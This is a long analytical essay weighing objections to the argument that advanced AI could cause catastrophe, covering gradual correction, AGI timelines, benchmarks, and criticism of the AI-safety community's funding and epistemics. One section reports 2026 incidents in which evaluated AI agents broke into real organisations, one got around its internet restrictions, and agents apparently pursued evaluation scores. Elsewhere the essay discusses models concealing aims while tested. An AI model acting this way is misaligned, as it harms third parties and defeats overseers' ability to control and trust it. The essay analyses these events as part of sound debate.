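Barnett and colleagues ask why anyone should expect such a sharp line. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off, but it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to go through a similar intermediate stage, when they can resist control only in some circumstances and people can see what goes wrong and correct it. Genetic engineering could eventually produce people able to defeat everyone else, but only after many intermediate generations. They also say trial and error is already working, because between GPT-1 and GPT-5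 OpenAI made its models far more obedient to users by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them, without discovering any general solution to alignment.

But the "first try" argument doesn't need a sudden jump. Even if AI improves gradually, there will be a first system that could take over if it tried, and everything developers know when they build it will come from systems that couldn't. The book illustrates this with dragons, which would be just as dangerous when fully grown however quickly they grew. Barnett and his co-authors answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. That is true, but it does little to answer the point about the first system.

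The key question is whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, and S.K. gives a reason to doubt that they do. The best current models can probably tell when someone is testing them, and a model that knows it would fail to take power has no reason to try. If such a model wanted power, it would behave well until an attempt became worthwhile. People would then find good results from weak systems most reassuring just when they should not be reassured. Microsoft's employees mostly want to go on living and would probably warn the rest of us about a plan to kill everyone, so the company is a poor guide to how such a model would behave.

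This reply makes the theory harder to test, as Barnett charges, because the more completely a dangerous AI would hide its aims, the less anyone could learn by watching it. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* mentions that researchers might learn to read a model's aims directly from its parameters, which would test the claim about hidden motives. But it describes this as a very high bar and adds that a pessimist could still say future systems will be built differently. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument, warning that lessons from language models may not apply to a superintelligence at all.

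Carlsmith thinks the first try need not be so demanding. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions safely, not one whose long-term goals would be safe for it to pursue without limit. He expects this aim to tolerate many more mistakes. Such an AI could have odd tastes and still be useful, provided it didn't act on them by taking power. This is a stronger objection to the book's argument than the Microsoft example, because it casts doubt on whether loosely matching drives would be fatal. It also gives researchers something definite to check: whether AI agents stay within their instructions.

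### The agent incidents of 2026

Over three days in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents that were being tested on their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

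At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Those evaluations dated back to April. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer delay to its largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and soon announced a much broader pause covering its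 most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also shelved a release planned for October because the new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

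Barnett and colleagues had written that people "rarely, if ever" catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. That is still true, since none of these agents is known to have had such a plan. But an AI can be badly misaligned long before it plots to kill everyone, and developers have now caught agents attacking real organisations without permission. The essay's evidence from millions of ordinary conversations does not help much here, because the July attack and the Anthropic breaches happened in evaluations. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had advised looking at strange and high-pressure situations for this reason.

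The essay was more accurate about motives. It predicted that the most plausible future risks would be those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking (another name for specification gaming). METR thought that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. That resembles the boat that went round in circles far more than an alien plan for the universe. About 500 of the agents did not take part in the attack.

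However, instrumental convergence would lead us to expect an ordinary motive, since even a dull aim such as a higher score can be a reason to seek access. In July, agents with an apparently narrow aim broke into another company's systems to pursue it, and they did not need to value power for its own sake to do so. The attack makes it harder to treat reward hacking as a nuisance and power-seeking as speculation, and it supports premise 3 more than any of the six cases in the book's supplement. It is weaker evidence for premises 4 and 5, because people noticed the attack and contained it.

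These events can test a prediction that some optimists had made. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* attributed most of the faults people called misalignment in current models, such as sloppy work and overstated results, to a lack of ability, and predicted that they would go away as models became better at judging their own work. The 2026 incidents are different, because an agent needs considerable ability to break into a real organisation. A more capable agent might do so more often unless developers also make it less willing.

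The record so far on trial and error partly supports both sides. The middle ground that Barnett and his co-authors described exists, because AI agents in 2026 could do serious unauthorised things and people could still stop them. The companies found faults, paused, added safeguards and started again, as the essay predicted. But this process depended on someone noticing the faults, and Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Another agent exceeded its limits in September, so the first corrections did not end the problem. This one repeat doesn't show that corrections are failing, since the September incident may have been less serious and nobody has published how many agents behaved properly.

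These incidents can't test the book's central claim, because every agent involved was too weak to stop people from responding. Neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor Barnett and his colleagues published odds of such an attack in advance, so each side can say the year went roughly as it expected. For a better test, both could predict now how often the next few generations of agents will exceed their instructions in unfamiliar situations, and whether fixing one kind of misbehaviour will reduce others. The book's theory should lose support if agents become much more capable while exceeding their limits less and less often, even when they see no sign of being tested. Barnett's theory should lose support if each correction mainly teaches agents to avoid detection.

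People have also tried to turn the disagreement into a bet. An ordinary bet on catastrophe is pointless for the pessimist, who could not collect after winning. In the comments on Barnett and colleagues' essay on the EA Forum, two readers discussed an alternative. The sceptic would pay $1,000 immediately, and the pessimist would repay $2,000, adjusted for stock market growth, if money still mattered at the end of 2034. The sceptic put the chance of human extinction this century far below 1 per cent, and guessed that the chance of not being repaid for reasons unrelated to AI was 25 per cent. The exchange stopped before they had settled the terms.

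## The objection that human-level AI is far off

Some forecasts of when AI will match human abilities gave dates that have already passed, so they are easier to check than the theory that a superintelligence would kill us. A critic who thinks human-level AI is far off disputes Carlsmith's premise 1, that capable planning systems will be possible by 2070. Critics often combine this substantive objection with a process objection, that people gain money and attention by forecasting an early date.

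### The rewards for an early date

In her July 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that anyone who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and that an AI project looks more valuable if AGI could come soon. ("Timelines" are forecasts of when AGI will arrive.) Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave it 1.3 billion euros, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure.

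Fear of rivals can also push forecasts earlier. In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to create AI with massively parallel computers. In response, American companies formed a consortium and the Defense Department started a large programme of its own. The Japanese project missed many of its goals, and some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to win government support. Griffes (2019), in *[Link] "The AI Timelines Scam"*, quoted a passage on the EA Forum in which Taylor describes hearing something similar in conversations about AI risk. People told her that others will build AGI soon and won't make it safe, so "we" must build it first and discuss strategy only in private.

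Despite her title, Taylor did not think that most of these people were consciously lying. She blamed motivated reasoning and norms that discourage doubters. For example, when Gary Marcus criticised deep learning (the training of large neural networks) in 2018, several researchers told him to propose an alternative or to go through academic channels. One of them, Zachary Lipton, replied to Taylor that she had quoted him slightly out of context and he was more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was.

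Other LessWrong readers replied that researchers also had incentives to forecast late dates. Many remembered the "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew, and thought that talk of early AGI would damage the field's credibility. One reader said that someone could have written an equally persuasive essay arguing that forecasts were biased towards late dates.

Taylor's examples are a good reason to discount a fundraiser's unsupported forecast, but they don't show that AGI is far off. She left the technical arguments for an early date mostly to Marcus, and admitted that she would have written a different essay, or none, if she had found merit in them. It is also too soon to judge the forecasts she distrusted. One organisation expected AGI by 2039, and 73 per cent of technology executives in a survey expected it by 2029. But a commenter who returned to the discussion six years later admitted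 to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact. Whatever their incentives, the boosters were right that most people underrated AI in 2019.

### No good argument for any date

Ben Landau-Taylor had spent years in the wider rationalist community, though one LessWrong reader described him as no longer exactly part of it. His 2025 essay in Palladium magazine is mostly about the political strategy of people who fear AI, but he also criticizes their forecasts, writing that there is "no good argument" for when AGI might be built. His objection to these dates resembles the complaint that nobody has data for the probabilities.

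LessWrong's Oliver Habryka thought this part of the essay was among the worst things he had seen from a writer he respects. Habryka expects AGI later than many of his colleagues do, so he was not defending an early date. He asked whether Landau-Taylor was rejecting probabilistic reasoning altogether or placing the burden of proof on only one side. He also quoted a sentence in which Landau-Taylor says there is "no firm ground for any prediction" about a technological breakthrough and then says what "seems more likely".

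Habryka is right about the burden of proof, because not knowing when human-level AI will arrive is no reason to expect it to be far off. Someone with no idea which of the next hundred years it will come in should put the chance of it arriving in the next ten at about 10 per cent. That is easily enough to justify some preparation. Another reader gave the example of asteroid defences, which are worth building even if no one knows when the next impact will be.

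Landau-Taylor's doubts are more persuasive as a description of how people form their forecasts. One commenter, who thought there were legitimate reasons to expect AGI soon, said that many believers repeat those reasons but can't discuss them in depth. The same commenter had talked to more than five funders about enhancing human intelligence, and every one had said that it didn't matter because AGI would arrive first. If that forecast is wrong, dismissing the work is a serious mistake.

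### Bouchard's missing abilities

The most detailed technical case that human-level AI is far off comes from Yarrow Bouchard, a forum writer who announced in early 2025 that they had given up on the effective altruist community. In *The sad decline of effective altruism* (2026), Bouchard argues that fear of AGI has made the movement unrecognisable and that people who miss the old version should start something new.

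Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, sets a high standard for AGI. It must learn from as few examples as a person needs and match people in reliability, originality and ability to adapt to new situations. Bouchard puts the chance that anyone builds such a system by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and later estimated the chance by the end of 2034 at under 1 in 5,000.

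In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard lists six abilities that current methods lack:

- Hierarchical planning, or handling tasks within tasks. Making a sandwich includes fetching bread, which includes stepping over the cat.
- Continual learning. A model stops learning when its developers finish training it, whereas people never stop.
- Learning from video. Text comes in words, which a model can predict one at a time, but a single pixel means nothing.
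- Data efficiency, or learning from few examples.
- Generalization, or coping with situations unlike those in the training data.
- Reliability. Being right 90 per cent of the time is useless for a job that people get right 99.999 per cent of the time.

AlphaStar, a program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, illustrates several of these. It first imitated 971,000 human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard generously assumes that a professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years of play, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much practice. Some players think its win rate levelled off because the few hundred opponents at that level played it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses, while it could not learn theirs.

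Bouchard's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) rejects the usual answer that companies can make up for inefficient learning with more data and computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning, one kind of training, by as much again as companies already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. The data for many skills doesn't exist. Therapists, for instance, record almost none of their sessions, for privacy reasons. A system that needs thousands of examples will also fall behind whenever the world changes.

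Bouchard argues that these faults are already visible in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. As evidence, Bouchard says that LLMs had been trained on most of what people have written and had answered queries from perhaps a billion users, yet had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field.

### Longer tasks and solved benchmarks

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures AI progress by the length of tasks that models can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), that length was three and a half minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos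 Preview. METR's January figures imply a doubling every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time doubles about every four months.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in March 2026 it made a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Bouchard accepts the chart as a careful measurement of performance on simplified tasks but thinks it provides no evidence about AGI.

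A 50 per cent success rate is also far below the reliability Bouchard has in mind. If a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time is equally likely to fail at any moment, it will be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes, and 99.999 per cent reliable only on tasks of less than a second. But a gap this large need not take long to close. If the length of task that models can complete half the time doubles every four months, the model's successors would do 16-hour tasks with 99 per cent reliability after about two years, and with 99.999 per cent after five and a half. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long or whether failures are spread so evenly. Few people, however, could work for 16 hours with 99.999 per cent reliability.

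AI models have done well on several hard benchmarks sooner than either side expected. When Bouchard claimed that LLMs had made no progress on generalization, a commenter objected that OpenAI's o3 had reached human level on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that each give only a few examples of a pattern. Bouchard was less impressed after learning that o3 had made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. The commenter replied that o3 had still submitted a single answer, chosen by comparing its attempts, and that an earlier model could not have done this even with a trillion attempts.

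Bouchard called the ARC puzzles the most interesting LLM benchmarks and looked forward to the next version. The ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026. It puts a model into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve, and the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. Six months later, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

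In the discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (Bouchard, 2025), another forum user asked whether a score of 40 per cent on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest problems, would be a warning sign. The best score then was 18 per cent. The user expected models to master the set in about five years and to make real contributions to research mathematics in six to nine years. Bouchard doubted that the scores meant more than an LLM's high IQ score, and said that success in mathematics would matter only for mathematics.

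QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on the set was about 5 per cent when the problems came out in July 2025 and that Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had meanwhile corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says the others could contain errors. If even a few of the checked results are new, Bouchard's claim that LLMs produce no correct and novel ideas is now false for mathematics. His claim is harder to judge in other fields. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system, but a Copenhagen group told the New York Times that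 it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

These results count against Bouchard's view that LLMs barely generalize. They provide much less evidence about whether a model can learn from video or keep learning after its release.

### Benchmarks and paid work

Bouchard had good reasons to distrust benchmarks. Developers choose tasks that software can mark automatically, which excludes most of what people do at work. Small changes to a task can also show that a model's skill is shallow. Image models that recognised 99.6 per cent of objects in ordinary positions recognised only 67.1 per cent when researchers turned the objects to unusual angles, while people did equally well on both. In a 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. At least 59.4 per cent of the problems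 it examined closely also had faulty tests that rejected correct answers, so scores could be too high or too low.

Bouchard prefers to judge AI by what it does in the economy. AI looked weak by that measure in 2025. METR had found that programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with an AI assistant, and Bouchard also cited a failed forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code by September 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company accepted in May 2026. This figure is self-reported and covers only Anthropic's own code. Amodei's forecast was wrong for the world in general, though at Anthropic it seems to have been wrong mainly about the date.

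Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more useful software. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of large firms were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, while the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. So Bouchard's complaint about real work has held up better than the complaint about novel ideas. Some of the gap may close as firms reorganise around the new tools, but a system that could simply replace a worker should require less reorganising.

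The bubble Bouchard described has not burst. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. But valuations also rise in a bubble before it bursts, so this increase doesn't rule one out.

The shortest forecasts often assume that AI will speed up its own development. Bouchard thinks this is circular, because research requires adapting to the unexpected, which current systems do badly. The evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration is weak so far. Epoch AI's index of overall capability began rising faster in early 2024, but has since climbed at a steady 14 or 15 points a year. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind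 two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Anthropic reports faster change. It says the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, grew from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, although its own models made the ratings. Human-level AI may also arrive soon without AI speeding up its own development. On the steady trend alone, models went from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours in about three years.

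### How sure anyone can be about seven years

Someone could agree with Bouchard that AI lacks all six abilities and still find the estimate of 1 in 1,000 too low. Bouchard says it is impossible to tell whether AGI is 30 or 120 years away. But if AGI were equally likely to arrive in any year, a 1 in 1,000 chance over seven years would mean an average wait of about 7,000 years.

Bouchard responds that the missing ideas would need many years of work after someone had them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, challenged this in the comments on Bouchard's post. He wrote that people in 2018 would have thought it extremely unlikely that an approach found in one or two obscure papers would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and pass PhD exams in every field within seven years, but that this happened. Byrnes added that the next approach could grow faster, because researchers now have far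 more computing power and better software.

Bouchard answered that LLMs were still not AGI after seven years, so the example shows that seven years can bring a lot of progress, but not that it is enough time to reach AGI. Another commenter pointed out that engineers have tuned much of today's software for LLMs, and that a different approach would have its own bottlenecks. These are fair replies to the claim that AGI will probably come by 2032. But Byrnes was making the weaker claim that Bouchard's error bars are too narrow, and one surprise of that size in the past seven years is enough to make odds of 1,000 to 1 look overconfident.

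Other forecasters' estimates differ by decades. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus's forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Part of the spread comes from definitions, since the institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its medians also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert thought 80 per cent likely. The institute has separately said that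 recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Bouchard can cite those late medians to support a late date, but not near-certainty. Bouchard also relies on a survey in which about three quarters of AI experts thought scaling up LLMs was unlikely to lead to AGI. As a forum user replied, people who call something unlikely may still give it a 10 per cent chance.

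### What a later date would change

If Bouchard is right that premise 1 has a probability of 10 per cent instead of 65, Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe by 2070 falls from about 5 per cent to 0.8. But Carlsmith's probabilities for the other five premises multiply to about 8 per cent, and that is the risk people would face whenever such systems did arrive, if nothing else had changed by then. A later arrival would move the danger past 2070. An argument about timing could rule it out only by showing that AI will never reach this level, and Bouchard expects that it eventually will.

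The best reason to find a late date reassuring is that other things would probably have changed by then. Researchers would have had decades longer to work on alignment, which could lower the probability of premise 3. Habryka thinks that several other technologies likely within thirty years, including ways of enhancing human intelligence, would greatly improve how people govern AI. One LessWrong user, however, doubted that even a hundred years would be enough to solve the technical problems, and another replied that the past ten had already produced useful first steps.

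A late date would also weaken the case for working on the problem now. Bouchard argues that if AGI depends on science that doesn't exist yet, nobody can know what to prepare for. A forum user replied that most current work tests existing models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, which doesn't depend on a forecast of AGI. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, goes further and says most new forecasts are irrelevant to anyone with a robust plan, such as her campaign for a pause. Her claim holds when the forecast date moves by a year or two. If it moved to 2090, an immediate pause would be much harder to justify, and a funder might reasonably prioritise malaria.

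However, dangerous AI could arrive before Bouchard's AGI. Bouchard says that only a system as efficient, reliable and adaptable as a person could cunningly take over the world. Carlsmith's premise 1 requires less. A planning system that excelled at hacking could satisfy it, even if the system had needed thousands of times more practice than any human hacker and couldn't learn from video or make a sandwich. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 presumably had most of the weaknesses on Bouchard's list.

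## The objection that the field forms its beliefs badly

Readers who can't check the case for AI risk themselves have to give some weight to the beliefs of people who study it, but several former effective altruists and rationalists think readers give those beliefs too much weight. Some blame institutions that reward agreement. Others think people believe in AI risk because of an ideology, or because the belief serves as a substitute for religion or meets a private emotional need.

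Both are process objections, so at most they can return readers to the view they held before they heard from the community.

### Money and deference

In Vox, Cremer begins her explanation with deference. She describes most effective altruists as clever young people with little expertise. When they doubt an argument about technology, they worry that they have misunderstood it and assume that the movement's leaders have worked out the details. Leaders gain status from their ideas about doing good, and can then use that status to redefine what counts as good. They rarely see results that could correct them, because nobody alive today will learn whether an attempt to help people 300 years from now succeeded.

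Money adds to the pressure. One effective altruist told Cremer privately that "about 10 people" controlled nearly all the movement's resources, and called the result a "weird ideological cartel" in which dissenters waste their time. Another said that after they tried to point out problems, someone decided they were a troublemaker who shouldn't get funding. Some people urged Cremer and Kemp not to publish their critique, for fear that donors would abandon the institutions where the two worked.

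Cremer's best documentary evidence is a draft leaked to her in 2019. It showed that staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism were testing a way to score attendees at its conferences by their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", or PELTIV. The criteria included integrity, IQ and being "value-aligned". Someone with an average IQ of 100 lost points. People who worked on global poverty or climate change scored low, while those who worked on AI or for effective altruist organisations scored highest. If organisers used such scores to decide whom to encourage, the share of active members who worried about AI would rise even if nobody changed their mind.

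There is no sign that the scores decided anyone's career. The person behind them told Cremer the centre had dropped the idea, though Cremer thinks similar measures replaced it. On the EA Forum, one reader compared the draft to the databases that charities such as Greenpeace keep on potential donors, but another doubted that those databases usually include guesses about people's IQ.

Current figures confirm that the money is concentrated. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant applicants, estimates that Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025, about 72 per cent of the giving it lists for that year. It projects that the foundation will give $1 billion in 2026, or about 54 per cent of the total, although that sum also covers other catastrophic risks. These estimates are rough and may count some money twice. Moskovitz, Coefficient's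 main donor, also put $29 million into the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn put in the other $34 million.

More than ten people now advise on how to spend the money. Coefficient has 43 grant staff on teams that focus on AI, and twelve people made recommendations for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, has fifteen confirmed evaluators. They include Yudkowsky and Soares, but also Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who quit effective altruism. So someone who rejects the movement can still influence who gets money, though it is less clear that someone who rejects the AI risk argument could.

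The more strongly funders select for worry about AI, the weaker a grantee's worry is as evidence that the danger is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of people who study the question carefully would become worried if the danger were real, and 30 per cent if it weren't. Learning that one such person is worried should double a reader's odds that the danger is real. Now suppose that funders support nine in ten of the worried people and one in ten of the others. Then 93 per cent of grantees would be worried if the danger were real, and 79 per cent if it weren't, so learning that a grantee is worried should raise the reader's odds by only about a sixth.

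Deference matters more as a community grows. If *n* equally reliable people make errors that have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average opinion is as informative as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. A correlation of 0.1 is fairly weak, but it makes a thousand people worth only about ten. Another nine thousand members would add almost nothing.

Nobody knows how strong either effect is, and private messages to one critic aren't enough to measure them. Researchers could measure them by recording applicants' views about AI and then checking who received money, or by comparing what staff say publicly with their answers to an anonymous survey. Cremer's explanation would be much better supported if funders turned down able sceptics, or if employees privately gave much lower probabilities of catastrophe than they did publicly.

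The evidence so far is mixed. The Future of Humanity Institute funded Cremer's doctorate while she criticised the field, and Vox published her essay after accepting a grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation for its Future Perfect section. Carlsmith was working for the movement's largest AI funder when he published a risk estimate far below those of several people at MIRI. So the institutions have tolerated criticism of themselves and large disagreements about how big the risk is, but none of these examples involves a grantee who thought it was negligible.

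Cremer also sees the collapse of FTX as a failure of the movement's judgement, since people obsessed with rare disasters didn't see their own donor's coming. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that if the staff of Bankman-Fried's grant-making fund couldn't see a threat to the fund itself, he doubted they could predict existential risks in far more complex systems.

EA Forum readers replied that investors such as Sequoia and SoftBank, who had billions at stake and more relevant expertise, had missed the problem too. One reader answered that those investors had been hurrying to close a deal, while some leading effective altruists had mentored Bankman-Fried and known his colleagues for years. The leaders' failure to see the problem is a good reason to distrust their judgement of people they like and depend on. But they underestimated the risk at FTX, so that failure is weak evidence that they exaggerate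 the danger from AI.

### A field that reviews itself

Many AI safety researchers also work largely outside the university system. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field with its own training programmes, donors and places to publish, whose members often live with, date and employ one another. Many researchers post their results on LessWrong because they expect AGI soon and even the fastest conferences take about three months. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that one reason such researchers gave him for avoiding academic venues was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

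Reviewers who share an author's assumptions are unlikely to question them. Some academics who study language processing say this has already wasted effort, because newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of what the parts of a neural network do) keep rediscovering existing methods.

A more serious worry concerns research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims from its developers. In 2025 a team of researchers compared this work to studies of ape language about fifty years earlier. Researchers believed that chimpanzees had learned to sign in sentences, until recordings suggested that the animals were often copying their trainers. The team warned that people who fear AI may similarly read too much into odd behaviour, and noted that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming.

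The team took the danger seriously and wanted more careful experiments. Outsiders could run them by repeating the best-known scheming studies and having the transcripts judged by people who don't know what result the original researchers expected. If most of the apparent scheming disappeared, insiders' agreement about it would be very weak evidence, and premise 3 would lose some of its support. The July 2026 attack is harder to dismiss as over-interpretation, because Hugging Face disclosed it and was not running a study of scheming.

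Insiders also criticise one another. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, funders have distorted the choice of solutions, which is different from persuading people that there is a problem. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, so it helped pay for this criticism.

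### Ideology and religion

Torres's explanation starts with what people believed before they thought about AI. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four look forward to technology transforming human nature, and some also to minds spreading through space. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They think its discriminatory attitudes survive among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

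People may also believe in AI risk because they already expect technology to bring either paradise or ruin, and so need little evidence to accept that AGI is coming and will determine which one occurs. Gebru and Torres offer a history of ideas as evidence, and Torres, a former believer, can also draw on personal experience.

But the paper is mainly about how AGI became such a dominant goal. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, presents it that way on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. A summary by Globaia does too, and adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. We can know why companies want AGI without knowing whether it would be safe. Gebru and Torres advise researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build AGI, and someone who accepts the AI risk argument could give the same advice.

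The link to eugenics adds little, because rejecting an idea only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A better argument for the ideological explanation is that the same people often hold both extreme hopes and extreme fears about AGI. One LessWrong reader thought it should "raise some eyebrows" that the people most afraid of AGI are also the most afraid of not developing it. Another reader offered a simpler explanation. In the Second World War, those who thought an atomic bomb would decide the outcome had the strongest reasons both to build one and to fear it. Similarly, a belief that AGI could do a great deal would explain both the hope and the fear without any shared ideology.

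Researchers could test the two explanations by giving Carlsmith's report to people who had never thought about AI risk, after asking about their views on technology and the future. If it convinced transhumanists and almost nobody else, that would suggest that people are persuaded mostly by their worldview. The correlation between the errors of the field's members might then be 0.5, in which case the opinions of a thousand members would provide only as much evidence as those of two independent people. The arguments themselves would still count, as would the opinions of people who don't share the worldview.

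Critics outside the communities offer similar explanations. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) links belief in superintelligence to science fiction and religious longing. He thinks fiction can make an idea seem respectable whether or not it is valid. He also objects to the argument itself, saying we have no reason to expect software with a fixed goal to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. But instrumental convergence concerns power as a means to other goals, so his objection addresses something closer to the version of the argument found in films.

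The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* says that some accounts of leaving effective altruism sound more like a loss of faith than a change of mind. In one, Kerry Vaughan-Rowe recalls energetic people who slowly lost their spark after joining. Stories like these suggest that the movement can take over people's lives, but that is no more a reason to doubt its members' beliefs than it is to doubt those of doctors or political campaigners, whose training or work can be just as consuming.

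Calling the movement a cult explains little, because almost any close group has jargon, admired leaders and disappointed former members. Cremer herself thinks it is a mistake to dismiss effective altruism as a cult. A more informative question would be whether members can reject a central belief and stay. Barnett and Sevilla both doubt that a violent AI takeover is likely, and neither has announced that he is leaving.

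### Fear and the wish to matter

Michael Smith, who writes as Valentine, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012 and taught there. He says he "mostly left" the rationalist scene in late 2018, though he has continued to post on LessWrong. By his own account, he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

In a LessWrong post, Valentine argued that many people who worry about AI are dwelling on the end of the world to avoid an old pain that has nothing to do with AI. He compared this to alcoholism. A drinker numbs a feeling that seems unbearable, but drinking doesn't remove its cause, so the feeling returns and the drinker drinks again. Valentine told one reader that there was "basically no point" in working on AI risk without dissolving this pattern, or at least becoming fully conscious of it.

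In the replies, one reader thought that the advice would once have helped them enormously, but still believed that AI might kill everyone. Others said that the description didn't fit them at all and that they expected AGI to wipe out humanity anyway. Another reader had worried as a teenager about nuclear war and environmental collapse, and eventually traced the anxiety to a fear of dying. That story supports Valentine's view, because the dread began long before the reader worried about AI.

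Other evidence suggests that the belief can come before the distress. A rationalist who had talked with well over a hundred people as they began to take such scenarios seriously found that the process could disrupt their lives more than losing a childhood religion. Some could no longer enjoy a day at the beach, or wondered whether they were still allowed to buy hot cocoa. Because their distress resulted from the belief, it can't explain why they held it.

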